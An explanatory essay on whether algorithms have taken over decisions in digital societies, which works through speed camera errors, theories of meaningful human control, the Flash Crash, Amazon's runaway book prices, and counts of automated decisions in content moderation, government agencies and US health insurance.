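# Algorithmic Decision-Making in Digital Societies and the Question of Human Control

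## What does it mean for an algorithm to decide, and for a person to be in control?

Automated decision-making is the use of algorithms to make, or largely determine, decisions that affect people. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. The algorithms discussed here run on computers and follow rules that people wrote or that a program learned from data. Tax offices use them to pick returns for audit, banks to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort applications, and online platforms to choose what each user sees. Automated decision-making depends on digitalisation, the move of records, services, work and trade onto computers and networks, but a service can be digitalised without automating its decisions. For example, a council may put its paper forms on a website while its officials still decide every case.

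Many writers hold that algorithms now make the decisions that digital societies depend on, that the Covid-19 pandemic accelerated this, and that people are losing control of technology as a result. "Decide" and "control" can each mean several things, and people who disagree about this claim often mean different things by these words. A speeding fine is a good example for distinguishing these meanings because the algorithm behind it is very simple.

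### From speed limit to fine

The stages of an automated decision are an aim, data, a rule or score, a threshold, an action and an appeal. On an English motorway with variable speed limits, for example, overhead signs might show 50 miles an hour at busy times and 70 at others. Ministers and road officials set the aim when they choose to slow traffic, and to do it with cameras rather than patrol cars. The data are the speed of a passing car and the limit in force at that moment, and a rule that people wrote compares them. The threshold is how far over the limit a car must go before anything happens, and a police force that ignores the first few miles an hour has made a policy decision covering thousands of drivers.

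The next step is to act on the record. National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways, supplies the cameras but cannot fine anybody. It sends the records to the police, who examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute. The police do not enforce every camera activation, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). A driver who thinks the record is wrong can contest it.

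People make choices at all of these steps except the measurement and comparison, which is where the system failed. After an upgrade that began in 2019, some cameras lagged behind the signs, by around ten seconds according to The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*. If a sign changed from 50 to 60, a camera could record a driver doing 58 as speeding even though the driver was within the new limit. National Highways has identified about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million on the roads concerned, or fewer than one in 2,200.

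An error that rare is hard for the people running the system to notice, and this one came to light because a member of the public had dashcam footage. Tracy Westall, who led an independent review, wrote that the fault could have gone undetected without it (Primary Ignition, *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas*, 2026). The local police force alerted National Highways on 25 January 2025, after an offence on the M5 motorway. National Highways told the government on 10 September, according to the transport minister's statement to Parliament (Lightwood, *Roads Infrastructure*, 2025). It did not order its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police until 17 October (Department for Transport, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*), nearly nine months after the police alert.

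The appeal step eventually worked because one driver had evidence from outside the system. A driver without a dashcam had the same right to object but much less evidence to support an objection. It therefore helps to distinguish legal rights of appeal from contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. The English fault was not an isolated case. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that defects in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences.

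### Who or what sets the rule

A person wrote the camera's rule, so an engineer can read it, dispute it and find any line that is wrong. This gets harder as people write less of the rule themselves.

A statistical score replaces the yes-or-no rule with a number calculated from past cases. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of employment services, where an algorithm predicts how employable a jobseeker is from facts such as age, gender and care duties, then recommends a treatment, such as paying for a course. People choose which facts to use, which outcome to predict and where to set the cut-offs, but the past cases determine how much each fact counts.

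In machine learning, a training program works out from examples which features of a photograph or a bank record matter, and often nobody could write the result down as a rule. The line between machine-learned models and statistical scores is blurred, since a score fitted to data is a simple kind of machine learning. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) recounts the case of a model that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but did it by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. No one chose snow as the test, though people did choose the photographs from which the model learned it.

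With an AI agent, people hand over the method too. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions on the way. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four marks that make a system more of an agent:

- it can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- its actions take effect with no person in between;
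- it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective;
- its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary, whereas someone using an agent just names the topic. A system is not an agent merely because it runs unattended. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but only do a narrow job. The same is true of a speed camera. They also insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Agents were not yet in wide public use when they wrote. By October 2026, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) had devoted a chapter of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic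 AI* to governing agents.

It also matters whom the decision serves. On a single car journey, a satnav can make a decision for the driver by picking a route, cruise control can make decisions with the driver by holding the speed while the driver steers, and a camera can make a decision about the driver by recording an offence. The driver can ignore the satnav or switch off the cruise control, but the camera is operated for someone else. Most of the worry about automated decisions concerns cases like the camera, where the person subject to the decision is not the customer.

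### Where the person stands

Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A speed camera system could stop at different points in this sequence. It could measure a car's speed and leave the rest to an officer, or it could also recommend a fine for the officer to approve or reject. Both are decision support, meaning that the algorithm supplies something a person should weigh before deciding. If the system instead looks up the owner's address and posts the fine, it makes a solely automated decision, which takes effect without a person having meaningfully considered the case.

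A great deal hangs on "meaningfully". If an officer approves four hundred fines an hour without opening the files, the fines are solely automated in everything but name. (Laws draw the line in their own ways.)

The person's position is usually described in relation to a loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. A human over the loop doesn't see individual cases, but sets the aims, reviews the overall results and can shut the system down. False records still got through English speed enforcement, even though it had people in all three positions: police officers who examined the evidence, National Highways staff responsible for the equipment, and, above them, ministers and the Home Office, which had to approve the cameras.

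### What control takes

A person in the loop may lack the knowledge, power, time or motivation to control the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) treats oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk and sets out four conditions for doing it effectively. The person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and the available remedies (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

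Any one of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. Overseers lack power when they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers. Halting a whole production line is costly, but it is a real option if the person can do it. Time matters because a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, or even to press the button. Boredom can weaken self-control, as when someone has to watch a fleet of driverless vehicles and nothing ever happens. Bureaucracy can also remove the reason to act. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a result stand because they lack a good explanation for changing it. The later paper *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds that whether people want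 to oversee well depends partly on whether the job is satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues hold that knowledge, power and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Some evidence suggests that people feel this connection. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those who had one. In the camera case, the police could drop a prosecution and presumably had no wish to punish the innocent, but they lacked the knowledge that effective oversight requires because they relied on the integrity of the data that National Highways supplied.

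### Control without anyone watching

So far, control has meant control by an individual who deals with cases as they come. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is too narrow. They study "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments demanded such control before anyone had defined it precisely. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that mechanism and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

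The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. The wolf detector fails this condition because it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The faulty speed cameras also failed it, though to a lesser degree. The reason for a fine is that someone broke the limit in force, but for some seconds the cameras were responding to a limit that no longer applied.

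The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and that this same person understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the condition, so nobody has control. The division of labour on the motorways looks similar, with one body responsible for the equipment and another for the prosecutions.

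Neither condition requires human involvement at the moment of decision, though people disagree about this. In the weapons debate, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda replies that careful planning beforehand can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's principle but doubt that current procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. If they are right, a fully automatic speed camera that works properly and is run by officials who understand it and answer for it can be under better human control than one where a clerk presses "approve" on every fine.

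They acknowledge that tracking requires a response to the relevant human reasons without settling whose reasons those are. The reasons may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, so it is always worth asking which human has control. They may also be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control of it.

### Control by whom

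At least three parties could be the ones in control, and arguments about control often switch between them. The person affected has control if they can avoid, influence or contest a decision. The official or firm that decides has control if it can get the results it wants from the system. Society as a whole has control through elections, laws and courts, which determine what such systems may do and whether they should exist.

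In employment services, one person can gain control at another's expense. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm to serve public goals such as lower unemployment among women, from the practical decision-maker, the caseworker who reviews its recommendations. If caseworkers can override the algorithm freely, the strategic decision-maker has no control over which goals the system serves. Limiting overrides does not remove the problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even when caseworkers can change only a small fraction of recommendations, a policymaker who ignores caseworkers' behaviour can pick the wrong algorithm. In their test on a standard dataset, a limited number of overrides had a large effect. One remedy they offer is to choose the algorithm that would do best if caseworkers used their freedom in the worst possible way.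 An override gives the caseworker more control but may take it from the voters who backed the policy, and jobseekers gain or lose depending on which caseworker they get.

Fines can also divide the groups that hold control. In late 2026, police in South Australia withdrew 8,383 fines worth about 4.7 million Australian dollars, according to Tiền Phong's *Úc*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. A technical standard required police to check mobile cameras before each day's work, but they had been doing so while the cameras were already running. The police maintained that the cameras were accurate and that the drivers had been speeding. Tiền Phong's *Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình vận hành* explains that the problem surfaced in the court case of a motorcyclist recorded at 168 kilometres an hour in an 80 zone. Society controlled its officials here by holding the police to the law. Drivers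 who had not yet paid escaped their fines, but the 70,184 fines already paid will not be refunded. If the police are right about the cameras, the public also lost some enforcement against drivers who were speeding.

Society's control is blunter than a caseworker's or a judge's. Voters and ministers rarely correct a single fine, but they can get rid of the whole system. Carscoops' *Toronto Pulled Its Cameras And Speeding Jumped 480%. The Math Says Relax* (2026) reports that Toronto has removed its speed cameras. In England, a case that began with one person trying to get out of a ticket led the Home Office to revoke its approval of the faulty camera model in November 2026. Jervis's *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (2026) reports that this in effect makes the model unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways has put on extra patrols and video monitoring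 instead.

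## Who says that algorithms have taken over, and what exactly do they claim?

The fear that technology has escaped human control is much older than automated decisions. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many modern writers had described machines as out of control, and how much truth there was in it. He argued that a society can lose control of machines that have no will of their own. This happens through ordinary choices, because a complex technology only works if people rearrange much else around it. A country that comes to depend on cars, for instance, has to supply roads, fuel and traffic police. People also adjust their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a police force might measure road safety by the number of fines its cameras produce.

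Winner could be right even if nobody ever handed a decision to a machine. This makes his argument hard to test, because almost any change of aims after a new invention could count as evidence for it. Later writers made narrower claims, and they disagree about who or what has gained the control people have lost.

### Rule by algorithm

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze applied the worry to computers in a short essay on "societies of control", published in French in 1990. Michel Foucault had described how prisons, schools and factories discipline people by enclosing them. Deleuze thought that a looser kind of power was taking over, and illustrated it with a city imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where residents open barriers with an electronic card that works on some days and not on others. A computer tracks where they are and determines where they can go, though nobody locks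 them up. In *Freedom in the Society of Control*, Laniuk (2020) applies the idea to banks, courts and employers that use algorithms to accept or refuse people. He fears that such systems keep people in the social position where they started. In all these cases, the people subject to the system have lost control, but those who run it may still have a lot.

The sociologist A. Aneesh called this kind of order "algocracy" in *Virtual Migration* (2006). Prices shape what people do in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. For example, a clerk can bend a written rule but cannot submit an online form while a required box is empty.

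The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), turned Aneesh's term into an argument about political legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. He models it on David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding good outcomes, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because citizens are owed reasons that they can understand. Danaher makes the same objection to rule by algorithms:

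- Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
- This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's concern is separate from privacy, since people might agree to give up their data and still be unable to follow what happens to it. He also thinks a rough explanation is not enough. A tax office might say its system picks out likely evaders, but he thinks citizens must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses. He sees several obstacles to this. Firms protect their methods as trade secrets, and governments keep theirs quiet so that people cannot game them. Machine-learned models are hard to interpret, and programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until hardly anyone can follow the whole.

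Danaher does not want to scrap these systems. An algorithm may help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders, and a carefully built one might be less biased than the officials. But he doubts that the usual remedies work. If only a few experts can review an algorithm, power passes to them. If every citizen has a personal AI assistant, people might just defer to the assistant instead. He points to chess teams made up of people and computers, where top players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the machine too often.

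The weak point is how much the public must understand for government to be legitimate. Few taxpayers could say how a human inspector chooses whom to audit. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts, but regards this as a compromise that society should overcome if it can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the premise, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Whether algorithms limit understanding also depends on the algorithm. A speed camera's rule is easier to grasp than a patrol officer's hunch, while a machine-learned risk score may be much harder to grasp.

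### Companies in control, and a demand from Vienna

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that control has passed to companies. Online firms collect far more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and others. A prediction is more reliable if the firm can help make it come true, so firms have a reason to move from watching people to steering them. On this account, the algorithms are under their owners' control. Zuboff's case therefore depends on how well firms can steer people rather than on how much data they hold.

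The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which a group of mostly academic authors published in May 2019, calls for people to keep making the decisions that could affect human rights, and to answer for them. It also calls for automated systems to support human decisions and not replace them. The manifesto does not estimate how many decisions already break this rule.

The manifesto's rule also conflicts with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody present at the moment of decision. They could accept a fully automatic speeding fine, but the rule would require a person to make that decision if a fine counts as affecting rights.

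### People as the tool

The most radical version of the claim comes from the information systems researchers Demetis and Lee (2018). In *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact*, they argue that people and technology have swapped roles, so that technology now shapes and uses people. They had set out the argument and its main examples in a 2017 conference paper with the same title.

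Demetis and Lee draw on systems theory, which studies wholes whose behaviour differs from that of their parts. A system's environment is whatever lies outside it and affects it. A single program is a tool inside a human organisation, but Demetis and Lee argue that when many programs respond mainly to one another, they form a system of their own and people become part of its environment. People supply the inputs, react to the outputs and restart the programs after a failure. They also add more technology to manage the technology they can no longer follow, which makes the system even more complex.

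Demetis and Lee argue that even though people write the algorithms, the results are not simply indirect human decisions, because designers control their own program but not what happens when it interacts with others. Suppose one firm's program will sell a share at any price from $20 down to $10, and another's will buy at any price from $6 up to $12. They can trade only between $10 and $12. Most of the prices that each designer allowed for can never lead to a deal, and neither designer could have known this beforehand.

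The same is true of two people haggling over a used car. Long before computers, markets produced prices that no single trader had chosen, so the example does not show that people have lost something they used to have. Algorithms may make pricing faster and leave no one to balk at an absurd price. The case for a reversal of roles therefore depends heavily on the real examples.

### The $23.7 million book

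In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics book by Peter Lawrence. Both used software to set their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the seller profnath charged 99.83% of its rival's price, while the rival, bordeebook, charged about 127% of profnath's. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* says that bordeebook presumably had no copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. Together the rules raised both prices by about 27% a round, and apparently neither seller had set a maximum. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

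Demetis and Lee write that humans took ten days to notice and intervene. That matches the period from 8 to 18 April when, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen was watching the prices, so at least one person had noticed from the start. The sellers probably took much longer to notice. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reports that the cheaper new copy already cost $1,730,045.91 when a researcher in his laboratory first looked. A price that starts at $100 and rises by 27% a round takes about forty rounds to get there. If the prices changed about once a day, as they seem to have done while Eisen watched, the sellers had by then ignored the book for more than a month.

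Profnath then cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's software went to $134.97, and by 23 April the price was back up to $237.19. Demetis and Lee fairly describe this as a brief human interruption before the algorithms carried on. But the sellers had chosen the arrangement, and although they could change the price or end the arrangement at any time, they did not pay attention. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers set such rules themselves, using software from other firms. Buyers also had an alternative, since used copies cost as little as $35.54.

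Demetis and Lee also state that algorithms set the vast majority of prices on Amazon. In the passage they quote in support, sellers use pricing software to respond to competitors, but there is no figure for what share of prices the software sets.

### Who trades currencies?

Demetis and Lee's most striking claim is that algorithms conduct 85% of foreign exchange trading without any human intervention. Demetis repeats it in an article for The Conversation. The two cite *Rise of the Machines*, a 2009 working paper by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues. Its data cover only three currency pairs on one large platform where dealers trade with each other, and record only whether each order came from a person at a keyboard or directly from a computer.

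By the end of 2007, close to 60% of trading in the two main currency pairs, euro-dollar and dollar-yen, involved a computer on at least one side, as did about 80% of euro-yen trading. But only about 10 to 15% of trading in the two main pairs had a computer on both sides, and these are the only trades that algorithms could be said to conduct alone. In the most common type of euro-yen trade, a computer accepted a price that a person had posted.

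Chaboud and colleagues also found that computers' trades were more alike than people's, which could make price swings worse. On 16 August 2007, for example, computers as a group sold dollars heavily for yen, mostly to people, and the yen rose sharply. Human traders then began to buy dollars, which partly reversed the move. But over the two years studied, more algorithmic trading was associated with slightly lower volatility, if anything. In the version they published in 2014, Chaboud and colleagues still found that the similarity between algorithms did not harm the market, at least on average.

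These data are old, and algorithmic trading was growing fast when they ended. Newer figures cover the whole currency market but do not separate algorithms from people. The Bank for International Settlements' *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) reports that electronic trading made up 59% of turnover in April 2025, about the same as three years earlier. That includes trades people make by clicking on a price, so the share that algorithms handle alone must be lower. Traders still use voice methods for large or unusual deals.

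### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and ended the day 348 points down. Demetis calls this the biggest decline in the index's history, but in the same article he cites a larger one of 22.61% in 1987.

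Staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their reconstruction that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Mother Jones (2010) quotes the central passage and names the trader as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. At 2:32 p.m. the company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. It could have sold them as a block, hired an intermediary or managed the sale itself, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead it used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

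This rule treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so if 10,000 changed hands, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the early sales and then began to sell as well. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster even though real buyers were becoming scarce (CNNMoney, 2010). A sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

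Demetis and Lee point out that none of these programs had a bug. Each followed its instructions, and the crash came from the way they interacted. A 2017 study of trading records by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues gives this some support, finding that high-frequency traders in the E-Mini had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. The trades were also too fast for anyone to check one by one. Demetis and Lee put the average human reaction time for clicking a button at 215 milliseconds, while firms had laid a cable between Chicago and New York to save three milliseconds.

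Demetis and Lee go too far when they write that investigators could not identify a specific trigger. The regulators' staff described one, the fund's sell order, and so do Demetis and Lee. The order was not the only cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said that there was "no one culprit" and that buyers were already scarce when the sale began (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Some traders doubted the official account altogether, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The following year he pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

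People had therefore shaped the crash, by choosing an algorithm without a price limit or, in Sarao's case, by trying to deceive other traders' programs. They also shaped the recovery. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange briefly paused E-Mini trading, and after the market closed the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level. Demetis and Lee take the pause as proof that controlling technology now takes more technology. But officials had decided in advance when trading should stop, a form of control that works without anyone watching.

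People have not always done better when they handled the orders themselves. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented the Flash Crash's trades at absurd prices, but in the 1987 crash some brokers stopped answering their phones to avoid taking customers' sell orders. The Flash Crash is good evidence that people can lose control of a market for several minutes, but much weaker evidence that they have become the market's tools.

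### Four claims to test

The view that algorithms have taken over combines at least four claims, any of which could be true without the others. Most of the writers above published before 2020, so the claim about the pandemic was added later.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms make a large share of important decisions | Loans, benefits, jobs or prison terms often depend on an output that no person has properly considered | Algorithms mostly settle minor matters, or give advice that people really weigh |
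| People no longer change the results | Reviewers let through errors they could have caught, and appeals fail even when the result is wrong | Reviewers and courts correct wrong results, and officials fix or withdraw faulty systems |
| The pandemic accelerated this | Automated decisions grew faster after early 2020 than before, and the increase outlasted the emergency | Growth followed the earlier trend or fell back, or services went online while officials still decided |
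| The loss is hard to reverse | Institutions try to return to human decisions and cannot, because the staff or skills have gone | Institutions switch systems off and carry on at a bearable cost |

Whether algorithms seem to have taken over depends largely on how people count decisions. The currency figures show that the gap between cases where a computer took part and cases where no person did can be large. Search engines rank results billions of times a day, while parole boards hear far fewer cases, so algorithms would dominate a simple tally even if no parole board used one. A useful count has to account for what is at stake in each decision.

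A low rate of overrides is also ambiguous. Reviewers may accept nearly every result because the algorithm is nearly always right, or because they have stopped checking. Looking at cases where the algorithm is known to be wrong would help show which. *Digital Normativity* (Fourneret and Yvert, 2019) suggests why people might give in even when they are free to disagree. In its example, judges in Belgium receive an algorithm's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who wrongly goes against the estimate may take more of the blame than one who follows it. The paper still holds that people keep control, because they decide how to build algorithms and what to use them for.

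Showing that the pandemic sped up automation requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. A rise in automation between 2019 and 2021 proves little if it was already growing at the same rate.

Reversibility is the hardest to test, since people may keep a system simply because it works. Demetis and Lee say that many fields no longer have a manual fallback, a claim researchers could check. Winner proposed taking some technologies apart on purpose to learn how far people had come to depend on them. Neither test would detect what Fourneret and Yvert fear, that people born into a world of algorithms will never think of switching them off. The computer scientist Edward Lee argues that people never had this control to lose. Experts asked to forecast the future of human control have split. Toronto's removal of speed cameras and England's ban on a faulty model are weak evidence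 against irreversibility, since few other services depend on a speed camera.

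## How many decisions do algorithms make today, and which ones?

Nobody has counted all the decisions that algorithms make about people. Partial counts exist for some sectors, but they cannot be added up because some count decisions, others companies and others workers. The largest is the European Union's record of what online platforms remove or restrict, which lists about 1.6 billion fully automated decisions in six months. Most of that record concerns shopping listings. In benefits, health insurance and employment, where a decision can cost someone an income or a treatment, the figures mostly show how many organisations have the software and much less about what it decides.

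### Online content

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason whenever they restrict what a user has posted, and to send a copy to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed just over 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, or about 9 million a day.

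The database in which social media platforms report their moderation decisions comes closer than any other public source to a real count of automated decisions, but the platforms label the decisions themselves and do not all mean the same thing by "automated". Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million decisions that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, although it acted on posts almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with human review. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partly automated, while its own report gave very high levels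 of solely automated moderation.

These labels can greatly change the share of decisions counted as automated. TikTok's automated decisions alone make up about a quarter of the eight platforms' total. If Pinterest's decisions were also counted as fully automated, the share would be about half.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 matching entries in the database.

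Most entries have little to do with speech. Maynard, who republishes the data in monthly form, finds that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority, with hundreds of millions of entries a month. Almost all of these concern product listings that did not belong on the marketplace. The eight social media platforms made 630 million decisions in half a year, only about a sixth of the Commission's later six-month total.

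Some of these decisions still matter a great deal to the people they affect, such as a trader who loses an account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms and won 30% of the time. Users presumably appeal mainly when they think a decision is wrong, so the error rate across all decisions could be far lower. The 30% figure also combines automated and human decisions.

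### Benefits and tax

Australian laws state which federal agencies may let a computer program make decisions, so researchers can use those laws to identify which agencies to check. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner did this in October 2025. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* identifies 64 statutes that allow 23 agencies to automate decisions. The office's reviewers then searched the agencies' websites, as a member of the public might, to see which ones disclosed that they automate decisions.

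Only four of the 23 (17%) disclosed that they automate decisions: the tax office, the benefits agency Services Australia, and the departments for veterans and for health. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on when and how to automate.

The other 19 agencies may have nothing to disclose, because permission to automate does not prove that an agency has done so. The reviewers looked for outside evidence, such as press articles, and concluded that two more agencies were probably automating decisions. The true number is at least four, probably at least six, and could be all 23. OAIC did not ask the agencies directly. Even an exact count of agencies would not show how many decisions each one automates.

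According to the Australian attorney-general's department, most of these systems follow fairly simple rules, such as calculating a payment from a formula in legislation. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) gives automated tax processing as an example of government "through" algorithms, where people stay in charge and software carries out defined tasks. The software may decide a case without anyone looking at it, but lawmakers and officials have largely determined the outcome beforehand.

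Simple rules can still do serious damage if they are wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on income averaging to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, and a royal commission found that it did not comply with social security law. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* reports that a system in the US state of Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and that an audit found 93% of its accusations were wrong.

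### Health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In 2025, regulators from 16 states surveyed 93 health insurers about AI. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for the Kansas legislature, reports that 84% of them use it. That figure doesn't measure how many use AI for prior authorisation, because it includes insurers that use AI only for marketing or fraud detection. The survey also defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical models.

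The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), is more useful because it separates approvals from refusals. Of the 76 companies that sell major medical plans to individuals, 52 said they were using AI to approve requests, or planning or exploring this, while only nine said so for refusals. Prior authorisation also ranked last among ten business areas for models in actual use, at 29%.

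Insurers seem more willing to let software approve prior authorization requests than refuse them. At a regulators' meeting in August 2025, they said they approved about 20% of complete requests within minutes and expected to reach 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). Federal rules also encourage this. In private Medicare plans, a doctor or other qualified professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it, as CMS's *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) explains.

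### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional version, which the government runs itself, largely avoided prior authorisation until January 2026, when a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began. The trial covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Officials chose these treatments because they considered them prone to fraud or misuse, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Doctors can skip the authorisation request, but the claim then goes through a review before Medicare pays.

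Six technology companies use AI to help handle the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, aims for automatic approval wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Software in such a system can approve a request alone, and it may also influence refusals by determining which requests reach a clinician and with what recommendation.

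The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, but receive nothing for refusals that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. The share is up to 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the programme. The article also says Medicare's own actuary warned that this gave companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS replies that it audits the companies' decisions and penalises wrong ones. But records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency show that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10%.

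The same records contain the best available figures on refusals. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials and the company there, Cohere Health, estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. None of this shows how many refusals the software recommended, or how often a clinician disagreed with it.

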